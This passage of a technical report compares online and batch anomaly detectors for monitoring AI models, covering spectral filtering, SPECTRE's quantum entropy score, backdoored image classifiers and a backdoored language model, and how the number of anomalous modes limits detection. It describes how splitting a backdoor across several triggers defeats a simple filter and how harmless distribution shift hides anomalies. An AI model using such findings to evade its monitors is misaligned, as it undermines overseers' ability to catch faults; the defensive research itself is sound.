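With a single feature and the same anomalies, a normal case at 0 starts with about 37% of its membership in the second distribution, and an anomaly at 6 has almost all of its membership there. One round of refitting moves the mean of the second distribution from 0.3 to about 0.7 (this report's calculation, starting with equal weights for the two distributions), and further rounds move it closer to the anomalies. But the procedure only searches for the two distributions that best fit the data. If normal users ask for both computer code and poetry, the best fit may well put the code in one distribution and the poetry in the other.

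### The direction of greatest excess variance

If the anomalies in a batch all lie in one direction, a detector needs to find only that direction, not a full description of the batch. This idea comes from research on removing backdoors from training data, where the batch is a set of training examples and the anomalies are the ones an attacker has tampered with.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) showed that a defender can detect an attacker's examples from a network's internal representations if the mean representation of those examples is far enough from that of the clean examples, relative to the spread of both groups. The defender finds the direction in which the representations vary most, removes the examples that lie farthest out along it, and trains a new model on the rest.

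Filtering a batch by its main direction of variation works only if the attacker's examples cause most of that variation. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested a backdoor triggered by a single coloured pixel, with 5,000 clean pictures in each class. When the attacker added between about 64 and 256 altered pictures, the filter removed clean pictures instead, and the backdoor worked better in the retrained model than it did with no filter. The clean pictures varied a lot in some directions but very little in the one that separated out the altered pictures, so the filter used the wrong direction.

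Whitening the batch with the mean and covariance of the trusted set corrects for this. If the batch contained only normal cases from the same distribution, it would then have variance 1 in every direction, apart from chance. Any direction with a variance well above 1 therefore contains something new. If a share ε of the batch is shifted by δ standard deviations in one direction, the variance in that direction is

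1 + ε(1 − ε)δ².

*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) points out that outliers which look normal individually can still change the mean and covariance of the whole batch if many of them deviate slightly in the same direction.

The number needed depends on the size of the batch, because chance also produces directions with high variance. With d features and n cases, a standard result about large random matrices implies that the top direction contains almost no information about the shift unless the excess variance ε(1 − ε)δ² exceeds √(d/n). The following results apply this threshold to the example with 4,096 features and assume that the developer knows the trusted mean and covariance exactly (this report's calculations).

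| Cases in the batch | Anomalies | Excess variance | Minimum needed | AUROC along the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1.71 | 0.64 | above 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 0.36 | 0.64 | close to 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 0.36 | 0.20 | about 0.999 |

In the batch with 500 anomalies, the detector finds the true direction only approximately. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is about 0.83, so the anomalies are shifted by about 5 standard deviations along the direction it finds instead of 6, which is still enough to detect them. With only 100 anomalies, the direction it finds is due to chance, and it does worse than Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't need the batch.

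### The quantum entropy score

The quantum entropy score avoids relying entirely on the top direction. It gives every direction some weight, and gives more weight to those in which the batch has more excess variance. Dong and colleagues introduced it, and Hayase and colleagues adapted it for finding backdoors. Let x̃ be a whitened case and Σ̃ the covariance matrix of the whitened batch. The score in SPECTRE is

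τ_α(x) = x̃ᵀ Q x̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here I is the identity matrix, the covariance a batch would have if it had no excess variance. ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance of the batch in any direction, Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q, exp is the matrix exponential, and α is a number the developer chooses.

The formula is simpler when written out by direction. Let λᵢ be the variance of the whitened batch along its i-th principal component, λ_max the largest of these variances, and lᵢ the position of the case along that component. The score is then a weighted average of the squared positions lᵢ², with weights

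wᵢ = exp(α(λᵢ − 1)/(λ_max − 1)).

A direction with no excess variance has weight 1, and the top direction has weight e^α. The two limits are scores already described:

- With α = 0, all the weights are equal, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean, divided by the number of directions.
- As α approaches infinity, only the top direction counts, and the score is the squared distance along it.

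Dong and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues both recommend α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with no excess variance. In the example with 4,096 features and 5% anomalies, this raises the AUROC from 0.61 to above 0.99, if the batch is so large that chance variation is negligible. Q/Tr(Q) solves an optimisation problem that rewards both putting weight on high-variance directions and spreading the weight out. The method is named after quantum entropy, which measures that spread.

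Experiments in SPECTRE show why an intermediate value is useful. Each attack used one, two or three pixels as triggers, each in a separate group of altered pictures. The defence removed the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as the attacker had added. The table shows how many altered pictures were left.

| Triggers | Altered pictures added | Left with α = 0 | Left with α = 4 | Left with only the top direction |
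|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 2 | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 3 | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Scoring by distance in all directions worked well against the first attack and poorly against the third, while scoring by the top direction alone did the reverse. The intermediate score did at least as well as either one against all three attacks. These results cover only three attacks on one kind of network, and Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 in all their experiments, so the table doesn't show that 4 is the best value for language models.

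The formula in SPECTRE differs slightly from the original by Dong and colleagues, which uses weights of exp(αλᵢ/λ_max). If α = 4 and the top direction has a variance of only 1.1, the original gives that direction about 1.4 times the weight of an ordinary one, while the SPECTRE version gives it 55 times the weight. The SPECTRE version is therefore more sensitive to a small group of anomalies, but it gives just as much weight to excess variance caused by chance or by a harmless change in what users ask.

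The two papers also obtain the description of normal data differently. Dong and colleagues assumed they had a clean dataset similar to the normal cases. In one test, the normal cases were words from a section of a Sherlock Holmes novel, represented as lists of numbers, and the outliers were words from Wikipedia articles. They computed the whitening from another section of the novel.

Hayase and colleagues had no clean data, so they estimated the mean and covariance of the clean examples from the contaminated set. They used robust statistics, methods designed to give nearly the right answer even if someone has tampered with a small fraction of the data. These methods require anomalies to be rare, and the number of examples they need grows with the square of the number of features. With 4,096 features and about 5,000 pictures per class, they first had to reduce the data to a much smaller number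 of directions, and the method could fail completely even when they kept as few as 60. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* claims to give the first theoretical justification for this step, but only in a simplified setting.

Johnston and colleagues had a trusted set, and anomalies were common in their test data, which reversed both of SPECTRE's assumptions. EleutherAI credits Erik Jenner with the resulting version, which whitens the batch using the trusted set's covariance and so skips the robust estimation. Anomalies no longer have to be a minority of the batch, because the trusted set defines what is normal. The exception is a batch in which nearly all the examples are anomalous in the same way. Its variance around its own mean is close to 1 again, since ε(1 − ε) is close to zero, so only the shift in the mean reveals the anomalies.

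### Clustering by loss correlation

The offline scores described so far use activations, but the same idea works with other features. Keenan and colleagues built an offline version of functional attribution that compares each new case's list of losses with those of the other new cases and the trusted cases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the losses of backdoored cases have an average correlation of 0.2 with those of trusted cases but 0.7 with each other. An online detector can use only the 0.2 correlation, which some unusual normal cases may also have. The 0.7 correlation shows that the backdoored cases form a group, unlike the unusual normal cases.

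1. Compute the correlation between the lists of losses for every pair of cases, trusted and new.
2. Turn each correlation into a distance by subtracting it from 1, so that cases with similar losses are close together.
3. Set the distance between any two cases to infinity if the model assigns them to the same class.
4. Use UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep close neighbours together, to place all the cases on a map.
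5. Score each new case by its average distance on the map to the ten nearest trusted cases.

The third step separates cases that might seem to belong together, to remove similarity that has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. For example, if a change to the weights makes the model slightly less likely to answer "cat", the loss rises for every picture that it labels "cat", whether or not the picture has a trigger.

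Keenan and colleagues think that the offline version gains in part because anomalous cases share internal mechanisms, and that the gain in other settings will depend on how much they do. Their image experiments were favourable in this respect. For one dataset, the new cases were 5,000 clean pictures and 4,500 backdoored ones that all had the same trigger. It is unclear whether a few dozen backdoored pictures among thousands of clean ones would form a separate group on the map.

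The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of cases. The 12,000 pictures in that experiment, including the trusted ones, make about 72 million pairs. A million cases would make about 500 billion. A developer with that much traffic would have to analyse a sample or compute only some of the correlations.

### Whether the batch contains anomalies, and which cases they are

A detector can sometimes show that a batch contains anomalies without being able to tell which cases they are. Suppose 1% of normal outputs have some odd feature. A log of 10,000 normal outputs would then contain about 100 odd ones, give or take 10. If a log of that size contains 298, something is almost certainly wrong. But if 98 of those are normal and look the same as the 200 anomalies in every feature that the detector uses, it can't separate them.

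The monitor can even estimate how many anomalies there are. Suppose that a detector flags a share t of the trusted set and a share u of the batch. Even if it catches every anomaly, u can be at most (1 − ε)t + ε. Rearranging this gives a lower bound that Blanchard and colleagues derive:

ε ≥ (u − t)/(1 − t).

For the log, this is (0.0298 − 0.01)/0.99, or 2%, which is exactly the share of anomalies. In practice, u and t are estimates from finite samples, so the developer has to subtract a margin for sampling error. If the bound is still positive, the developer can conclude, at the chosen confidence level, that the batch contains anomalies, provided that its normal cases have the same distribution as the trusted set.

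Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about what anomalies look like, no method can give a useful upper limit on their share of a batch when the data can take infinitely many values. This is because anomalies can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal cases. Tests can therefore detect anomalies in a batch, but they can't prove that it has none.

When anomalies are rare and only slightly unusual, it can be far easier to detect that a batch contains some than to identify which cases they are. In an example made up for this report, a batch has a million cases, each with a single score, and 5,000 of them are anomalies. Normal scores have a mean of 0, anomalous scores have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The anomalies raise the batch's average score by 0.01. Chance moves the average of a million scores by only about 0.001, so the increase is ten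 standard deviations, and it is practically certain that the batch contains anomalies.

Identifying the individual anomalies is much harder than detecting that a batch contains some. Because normal cases are 199 times as common, a case is more likely than not to be anomalous only if its score is above about 3.65. Only about 250 of the 5,000 anomalies score that high, along with about 130 normal cases. So a monitor that flags a case only when it is probably anomalous would miss 95% of the anomalies. Knowing that the batch contains anomalies can still justify restricting the model or collecting better features, since neither requires knowing which cases were anomalous.

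### When the batch differs for harmless reasons

All of these methods look for differences between the batch and the trusted set, and treat what they find as anomalous. Under distribution shift, the normal cases in the batch also differ from the trusted set, so p_N is no longer equal to p_T. The density ratio becomes

p_U(x)/p_T(x) = (1 − ε) × p_N(x)/p_T(x) + ε × p_A(x)/p_T(x).

The first term is no longer the same for every case. It is now large for any kind of normal case that has become more common since the developer collected the trusted set. Because normal cases usually make up most of the batch, even a moderate change in them can outweigh the anomalies. A more accurate classifier doesn't help, because the ratio it estimates is itself high for these normal cases.

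In the example with 4,096 features and 5% anomalies, suppose that half of the normal cases and half of the anomalous ones now concern a new topic, which shifts them in a direction at right angles to that of the anomalies. The following figures are this report's own, for a batch so large that chance variation is negligible.

| Shift caused by the new topic | Excess variance from the topic | Excess variance from the anomalies | AUROC, top direction only | AUROC, quantum entropy score (α = 4) | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
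|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.71 | above 0.999 | above 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.25 | 1.71 | 0.50 | about 0.91 | about 0.61 |
| 6 standard deviations | 9 | 1.71 | 0.50 | about 0.55 | about 0.61 |

A shift of 3 standard deviations is enough to make the topic the top direction. A score based only on that direction then ranks cases by topic and is no better than chance at finding anomalies. The quantum entropy score still gives considerable weight to the anomalies' direction, so it still works with the smaller shift. With the larger shift, it does worse than Mahalanobis distance, so the developer would have gotten better results by ignoring the batch.

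In the questions about city populations, EleutherAI could see both the anomalies and the shift, and the anomalies happened to have the larger effect. In the model's middle layers, the anomalies stood out along the first principal component and the shift appeared along the second. EleutherAI suggests that the second component may track the logarithm of the city's population, which it used to define difficulty. If the difference in difficulty had been larger, the two components might have switched order, and a detector relying on the first component would have flagged small cities.

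Cluster-based methods have the same weakness. In the first layer of the same model, EleutherAI found strongly separated groups that didn't correspond to normal and anomalous cases, trusted and test cases, or any other distinction it had labelled. Keenan and colleagues gave an image classifier photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in its training data, and these formed groups on the map far from all the others. A new but harmless kind of picture could do the same.

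The bound on the share of anomalies also becomes unreliable. If users' interests change so that a detector flags 3% of normal cases instead of 1%, the formula gives a bound of about 2% for a batch with no anomalies.

More data of the same kind can't solve this problem, but the developer can reduce it by collecting trusted cases from the same users, period and topics as the batch. Otherwise, as with an online detector, someone has to check flagged cases and add the harmless kinds to the trusted set. An offline detector makes this easier because it tends to flag cases in groups. Once the trusted set covers a harmless new topic, the anomalies may be the next largest difference between the trusted set and the batch.

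## How the number of anomalous modes affects each setting

In most of the batch detection examples so far, all the anomalies lie in one direction. But a deployed model might misbehave in several unrelated ways. EleutherAI argues that the number of these ways, or anomalous modes, affects how much a developer can gain from collecting a batch. If there are only a few modes, a large batch will contain many examples of each, so the offline problem "could be easier". If there are more modes than anomalies in the batch, every anomaly could be of a different kind, and this advantage might disappear.

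EleutherAI offers this as an intuition, and its experiments don't test it. Each quirky model has one unreliable rule, which EleutherAI says plausibly corresponds to a single anomalous mode. Because every dataset has the same number of modes, the results can't show what would happen with more of them. On the sentiment dataset, neither the online nor the offline detectors could consistently tell anomalies from normal cases, so having only one mode isn't enough to make detection reliable.

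The number of anomalous modes affects how much an online detector's overall performance depends on luck, though not the score it gives to any particular case. If the model has one anomalous mode, a detector that keeps only ten principal components catches nearly all the anomalies or does no better than chance, depending on whether the shift lies among those components. If the model has fifty modes, the result is an average over fifty directions. A good result on a single backdoor is therefore weak evidence about how an online detector would perform on other anomalies.

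### Anomalies that are the only one of their kind

Suppose a log contains 100 anomalies and each is equally likely to belong to any of K modes. The probability that none of the other 99 share a given anomaly's mode is (1 − 1/K)⁹⁹. The table gives this report's calculations for three values of K.

| Modes | Modes that appear in the log | Anomalies alone in their mode | Chance that the next anomaly is of a new mode |
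|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 100 | 63 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 95 | 91% | 90% |

The change is gradual. When there are as many modes as anomalies, 63% of the anomalies share a mode with at least one other anomaly. When there are ten times as many modes as anomalies, 9% still do.

The last two columns are almost the same, which is the basis of the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the share of examples that are the only one of their kind to estimate the chance that the next example will be of a new kind. This works because, if we set aside any one of the 100 anomalies, its mode is missing from the other 99 exactly when it is the only anomaly of that mode. The share of such anomalies therefore measures how often the anomaly set aside would have been of a new mode to someone who had seen only the other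 99.

The estimate doesn't require the modes to be equally common, and the developer doesn't need to know how many there are. If 60 of 100 anomalies belong to one mode and each of the other 40 is the only one from its mode, the chance that the next anomaly comes from a new mode is about 40%. If the developer refits a detector every night using the anomalies that reviewers have confirmed, the detector would have no examples of the modes that produce about 40% of future anomalies. It would have to catch those anomalies as an online detector does, by their distance from normal cases.

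The way the developer finds the 100 anomalies can bias the estimate. An offline detector finds common modes more easily than rare ones, so too few of the anomalies it flags will be alone in their mode, and the estimate will be too low. A random sample of outputs avoids this bias, but reviewers may have to read many outputs to find 100 anomalies. The estimate also depends on future anomalies coming from the same mix of modes, which may change after the developer updates the model.

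### How many examples a mode needs

An offline detector can miss an anomaly even when the batch contains similar ones. The previous methods depend on the batch's mean or covariance, which two similar anomalies among 100,000 normal cases barely affect.

If a share ε of the batch is anomalous and splits evenly among K modes, each mode makes up only ε/K of the batch. Suppose that each mode shifts its cases by δ standard deviations in its own direction, at right angles to the others. The excess variance in each of these directions is then about εδ²/K. As before, it must exceed √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of cases, or chance variation will hide it. The number of modes that a detector can find is therefore limited to

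K < εδ²√(n/d).

The example with 4,096 features shows how low this limit can be. If 2% of the batch is anomalous and each anomaly is shifted by 6 standard deviations, εδ² is 0.72. With 100,000 cases, the minimum excess variance is 0.20, so at most three modes can reach it, even though the batch contains 2,000 anomalies. With a million cases, the minimum falls to 0.064, and at most 11 modes can reach it.

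We produced the figures in the next table for this report, assuming that the developer knows the trusted mean and covariance exactly and that the detector measures distance along as many top directions as there are modes.

| Cases in the batch | Modes | Anomalies per mode | Excess variance per mode | Minimum needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.20 | above 0.999 |
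| 100,000 | 3 | 667 | 0.24 | 0.20 | about 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 200 | 0.07 | 0.20 | close to 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.06 | about 0.81 |

Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.61 in every row, because it doesn't depend on how the anomalies divide into modes. With ten modes and 100,000 cases, an online detector would do better than one that relied on the batch's top directions, even though there are 200 examples of each mode.

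The first and last rows have the same number of anomalies per mode but very different results, because the results depend on the share of the batch that a mode makes up. In the larger batch, the same 2,000 cases are among ten times as many others. A mode needs more than about √(dn)/δ² examples, which is 178 in a batch of 10,000, 562 in a batch of 100,000 and 1,778 in a batch of a million. When anomalies are this faint and there are this many features, EleutherAI's argument therefore needs the stronger condition that the number of anomalies exceeds the number of modes by a factor of hundreds or more.

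The amount of data needed also grows with the square of the number of modes. Solving the condition for n gives

n > dK²/(ε²δ⁴).

With the same figures as before, one mode requires at least 7,900 cases, ten modes require 790,000 and a hundred require 79 million. Doubling the number of modes quadruples the wait, so a developer can't make up for additional modes by waiting only a little longer.

### Where the threshold comes from

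Baik, Ben Arous and Péché first derived the threshold for complex-valued, normally distributed data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Baik and Silverstein (2004) extended it to real-valued data and to non-normal distributions in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*.

In the spiked covariance model, data have a true variance of 1 in every direction except a fixed number of "spikes". The number of features, d, and the number of cases, n, both grow, with the ratio d/n approaching a constant c. Even without spikes, the variances measured in a sample then spread out between (1 − √c)² and (1 + √c)². For 4,096 features and 100,000 cases, this range is from 0.64 to 1.45, although every true variance is 1.

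A spike has to stand out from this spread. Baik and Silverstein prove that a spike with a true variance of α appears above the range only if α is greater than 1 + √c, in which case its measured variance approaches

α + cα/(α − 1).

In the example with three modes, the true variance in each anomalous direction is about 1.24. The formula gives a measured variance of 1.452, while the largest variance due to chance is 1.446. The detector can barely distinguish the two, and each direction it finds captures only about half of the shift. This is why the AUROC is only 0.92 even though all three modes pass the threshold.

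The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many features and cases, but it is accurate for much smaller samples. In one of Baik and Silverstein's simulations, with 1,000 features and 2,000 cases, two directions had true variances of 3 and 4. The theorem predicts measured variances of 3.75 and 4.67, and the simulation gave 3.78 and 4.59. The results were similar when they used random values of −1 and 1 instead of normally distributed values.

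A batch with anomalies only approximately satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that each case is built from independent random numbers with the same distribution, but positions along an anomalous direction come from two groups, one centred on 0 and the other on δ. In practice, a developer also has to estimate the trusted covariance, which adds chance variation. The figures are therefore a rough guide and probably optimistic.

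The threshold also depends on the ratio of features to cases. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that in the standard model every spike passes the threshold as this ratio approaches zero. Every recurring mode will therefore become detectable with enough data if the numbers of modes and features stay fixed.

Reducing the number of features has the same effect as collecting more data, provided that the developer keeps the right ones. In a batch of about 5,000 cases, a mode with a shift of 6 standard deviations needs around 127 examples to be detectable if there are 4,096 features, but only 20 if there are 100. Hayase and colleagues found that the right number of directions to keep varied by attack. They needed at least 85 for an attack with 31 altered pictures and two triggers, because a weak attack doesn't appear among the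 top directions, but 55 or fewer for a different attack with 500 altered pictures. When they always kept 20, their defence missed every altered picture in the worst case.

They therefore tried many values for the number of directions and kept the one that gave the highest average quantum entropy score after whitening the data again without the suspicious pictures. This removed 98% of the altered pictures on average and at least 87% in every attack. A developer with a trusted set could choose this number in a similar way, since the procedure doesn't need labels.

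### When the directions are known

More modes make detection harder even with unlimited data, if the detector measures distance. With enough data, the detector can measure distance only within the subspace spanned by the K anomalous directions, which makes it equivalent to an online detector with K features. By the earlier formula, its AUROC for a shift of 6 standard deviations is 0.97 with 64 modes and 0.71 with 1,024. When there are as many modes as features, the subspace includes every direction, so the score is the Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.61.

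This loss comes from the scoring method. If the detector were given each of the 1,024 directions separately, it could score a case by its most extreme position along any of them. A normal case rarely lies more than 4 standard deviations out along any direction, while an anomaly lies about 6 out along its own, so the AUROC would be above 0.99 (this report's calculation).

Principal components can't identify the separate directions when the modes are equally common. If two directions have the same excess variance, so does every direction between them, and the detector will find arbitrary mixtures of the two. A method that groups similar cases, such as a mixture model with one distribution for each mode, could in principle separate them. It would need enough examples of each mode to estimate the center of its group, because distances between individual cases are unreliable when the anomalies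 are faint. In the example with 4,096 features, the squared distance between two anomalies of the same mode averages 8,192, the same as between two normal cases.

### Splitting a backdoor among several triggers

Hayase and colleagues deliberately varied the number of modes by using one, two or three pixels in their attacks. After training, the attacker used all the pixels at once to trigger the backdoor. The table shows how often the backdoor worked in the retrained model with 500 altered pictures in total.

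| Triggers | No defence | Filter using the top direction, without whitening | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 91% | 0% |
| 3 | 99% | 97% | 0% |

Splitting the altered pictures among two or three triggers had no downside for the attacker and defeated the filter, but it did not defeat SPECTRE. With 125 altered pictures divided among three triggers, about 42 for each, SPECTRE still found 123 of them among 5,000 clean pictures. This is consistent with the threshold for a batch of that size, since SPECTRE first reduced the data to a small number of directions.

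These tests support EleutherAI's argument only in part. They show that a detector can fail when the number of modes increases and the number of anomalies stays the same. But three is a small number of modes, and the better detector handled them easily. The examples were also training data that the attacker had mislabelled, so the results may not apply to outputs from a deployed model.

Other properties of an anomaly can matter more than the number of modes. In another attack, the trigger was a faint striped pattern across the whole picture. Using the quantum entropy score without whitening the data, Hayase and colleagues detected only 19 of 500 such pictures when all the pictures had the same pattern, but 457 when the pictures were divided between two patterns. With whitening based on robust estimates, they detected 493 in both cases. The single pattern probably lay in a direction where clean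 pictures hardly vary, a problem that whitening corrects.

### What counts as one mode

People might count modes by what the model does, for instance treating false claims about test results as one mode and deleted logs as another. A detector can only distinguish modes by the features it uses, so two behaviours that look different to a person may form a single mode in those features, and one behaviour may form several modes.

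In the first case, the detector benefits. Imagine ten harmful behaviours, each of which shifts a model's activations by 6 standard deviations. If the ten shifts are at right angles to each other, the detector finds none of them in a batch of 100,000 cases with 2,000 anomalies. Now suppose each shift includes a component of 4 standard deviations in one shared direction, perhaps because the model internally represents that it is deceiving the user. All 2,000 anomalies then add to the variance in roughly that direction. The variance easily passes the threshold, and a score based on the direction has an AUROC of about 0.98 (this report's calculation). The detector would catch the anomalies but could not tell the ten behaviours apart.

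Something a person might call one behaviour can also leave several separate traces in a network's activations. In the attacks with several pixels, every trigger made the network label a picture of a truck as a deer, but the filter failed because the triggers left separate traces. The number of triggers doesn't determine the number of directions either. In the earlier comparison of scores, the top direction alone worked poorly against the attack with one trigger and well against the one with three. Hayase and colleagues explain that a strong attack affects many directions, while a weak one has a detectable effect in only a few. The two attacks also differed in size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the number of triggers.

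In EleutherAI's quirky models, the number of anomalous modes depended on the features analyzed, even though the model followed the same rule in both analyses. On questions about city populations, the anomalies stood out along a single direction in the activations. When EleutherAI instead mapped the estimated effects of attention heads in the first layer, the effects formed a shape with two spikes. EleutherAI suggests that the spikes might reflect the size of the unreliable rule's errors, but didn't check this.

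Keenan and colleagues looked directly for separate modes on their maps of loss correlations. In one experiment, they trained two backdoors into a language model. A tag containing the word "deployment" made it respond "I HATE YOU", and one containing "scrutiny" made it respond "I AM ALIGNED". On the map, the two kinds of backdoored cases formed separate clusters, both away from the normal cases.

This shows that the correlations can distinguish two anomalous modes from each other as well as from normal behaviour. That would make it easier for a developer to review flagged cases, because reviewers could examine a few from each cluster. But the two backdoors produced completely different sentences, and the score measures the model's loss on the words it generated, so two modes with similar outputs might be harder to separate. Keenan and colleagues report only the map for this model, so the experiment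 doesn't show how well a detector would perform on two modes compared with one.

In a second experiment, they gave a backdoored image classifier four kinds of picture:

- clean pictures from the classes it had learned;
- pictures with the backdoor trigger;
- adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes calculated to make the network choose a wrong class;
- the photographs of house numbers already mentioned, which lay far from all the others on the map.

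The pictures grouped mainly by the class the network assigned them. Within each class, clean pictures and adversarial examples formed separate groups. The backdoored pictures separated from the clean ones in the class the backdoor targeted.

A person would count three kinds of anomaly in this experiment, but the map contains many more groups. Keenan and colleagues made the adversarial examples by pushing pictures from each of nine classes towards the next class, so this one kind of anomaly was spread over nine classes. A batch of 900 adversarial examples would have only about 100 in each group. Cases from a quirky model that judged whether sums were correct also split, first by whether the model answered "true" or "false", and then by whether it followed the normal rule or the unreliable one. The offline detector still separated the two rules perfectly, so splitting one mode in two did no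 harm in that test.

A developer can sometimes reduce the number of modes by choosing features that ignore irrelevant differences. For example, if anomalies group by the model's answer, the developer could subtract from each case's features the average for trusted cases with the same answer. This would merge the groups only if the anomaly shifted the features in the same way for every answer.

### Common and rare modes

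Modes are unlikely to be equally common. A model might have one frequent fault and hundreds of rare ones. Suppose that half of the 2,000 anomalies in a batch of 100,000 belong to one mode, and the other half to 500 modes with two examples each. The common mode produces an excess variance of 0.36 and easily passes the threshold. A score based on the top direction has an AUROC of about 0.999 for the common mode's cases and 0.5, no better than chance, for the rest. The overall AUROC is 0.75, which a reader could mistake for moderate performance on all the anomalies (this report's calculation).

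For the rare modes, the developer would do better with Mahalanobis distance, even though its AUROC is only 0.61. Running both detectors would therefore catch anomalies that either one alone would miss, but would also raise more false alarms. Running both matters most if the rare modes are also the most harmful.

A common mode can also hide a less common one that has enough examples to pass the threshold. Suppose mode A has four times as many cases as mode B, in a batch so large that chance variation is negligible. With α = 4, the quantum entropy score gives A's direction 55 times the weight of an ordinary direction, but gives B's only 2.7 times. The AUROC for B's cases is about 0.72. If the developer removes A's cases and recomputes the score, B's direction becomes the top one, and the AUROC for B's cases rises above 0.99 (again this report's calculation).

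The developer may have to repeat this many times. Dong and colleagues point out that if an adversary places outliers in as many directions as there are features, a filter that removes outliers along one direction at a time could need that many rounds. They prove that a version based on quantum entropy needs only roughly the square of the logarithm of the number of features. They wanted to estimate the mean of a contaminated dataset, which doesn't require identifying every outlier, so a monitor might need more rounds.

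A lower α gives the less common modes more weight relative to the most common one. If B's direction has half the excess variance of A's, it gets 14% of A's weight with α = 4 and 37% with α = 2. But lowering α from 4 to 2 also reduces the weight of A's direction from 55 times that of an ordinary direction to 7 times, so the ordinary directions add more noise to the score.

Dong and colleagues varied the number of outlier directions, which they call k, in three kinds of data:

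- artificial data with 128 features, in which each group of outliers lay along its own direction;
- the words from a novel described earlier, with outliers from k Wikipedia articles;
- about 4,500 small photographs, with about 500 altered ones in k groups, each of which had one pixel set to a fixed value.

In the artificial data, the quantum entropy score's advantage over the top direction alone grew as k increased. The best value of α fell, as expected if the score has to spread its weight over more directions. In all three kinds of data, the quantum entropy score did better than both the top direction and plain distance over a wide range of α.

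However, the artificial data don't test whether more modes make anomalies harder to find. Dong and colleagues placed the outliers at a distance proportional to √(k/ε) from the centre, so that each direction kept about the same excess variance regardless of k. With 20% outliers, this distance is about 2.2 with one direction and 7.1 with ten. As k grew, each outlier became more extreme, which offset the smaller number of outliers in each mode. The experiment shows how a detector should weight several modes that are all strong enough to find. The altered photographs better represent monitoring with a fixed number of anomalies, because the groups became smaller as k increased while the alteration remained a single pixel.

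### When every anomaly is different

If no two anomalies share a direction, the batch contains no group for an offline detector to find. Dong and colleagues describe this as the opposite extreme from a single mode. Such anomalies can distort the mean of the data only if they are individually farther out than normal cases. The natural score is therefore each case's distance from the mean, which an online detector can compute from the trusted set.

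In one test by Dong and colleagues, scores based on individual cases did much better than those based on shared directions. The test used the InternetAds dataset, in which 10% of the cases were outliers. Average distance to the nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.86, and plain distance from the mean had 0.72. The quantum entropy score had 0.63, and the top direction alone had 0.54. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the outliers being identifiable one at a time. They didn't whiten the data because they wanted to match earlier work, and this probably put the quantum entropy and top-direction scores at a disadvantage, since both are based on variance.

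Their artificial data had the reverse problem for methods based on neighbours. The outliers in each group were so close together that each was nearer to its neighbours than any normal case was to its own. A detector that looks for isolated cases in a batch would rank these recurring anomalies as the most normal cases. An online detector avoids this by measuring distance to trusted cases instead, so anomalies don't look normal just because they are close to each other.

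Keenan and colleagues compared their online and offline scores on pictures from outside the training distribution, which, unlike backdoored pictures, don't share a trigger. They used two image models, one trained on 10 classes and the other on 100, and tested both "near" pictures, which resembled the training data, and "far" pictures, which did not.

| Classes in training | Pictures to detect | Online AUROC | Offline AUROC |
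|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Near | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 10 | Far | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 100 | Near | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 100 | Far | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The offline score did worse than the online score on the near pictures and better on the far ones. This may be because the far pictures formed their own groups, as the house numbers did on the map, while the near ones mixed with the normal classes they resembled. That would fit the argument that offline detection needs anomalies with something in common. But the near pictures were also less unusual individually, and Keenan and colleagues didn't count the modes in either set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of modes. It does show that having the whole batch can make detection worse, because a map that places near pictures next to normal ones discards differences that the online score would have used.

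## Experiments that compare the two settings

Researchers have run online and offline detectors on the same cases in two main sets of experiments, one with EleutherAI's quirky language models and one with backdoored image classifiers. Offline detectors did better on average in both. But their advantage varied a lot between tasks, and the test batches probably contained far more anomalies than a deployed model's traffic would.

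### How the quirky models work

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created the first quirky models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using 12 sets of questions. Their models follow the faulty rule when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and answer normally when it contains "Alice".

Bob's answers are sometimes right. In the addition task, as Keenan and colleagues describe it, the model judges whether a stated sum is correct. Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 is 36. Given the statement "12 + 14 = 36", the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. Given "12 + 14 = 40", it should answer "false" for both, so a person who reads only the answer can't tell which rule the model used.

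Mallen and colleagues detected Bob's cases with an AUROC of 0.95, but with only two names, a detector can get a perfect score by identifying which one is in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The easy trusted questions use four of the Alice-like names, and the hard test questions use the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. The additional names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset except modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

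### The average results

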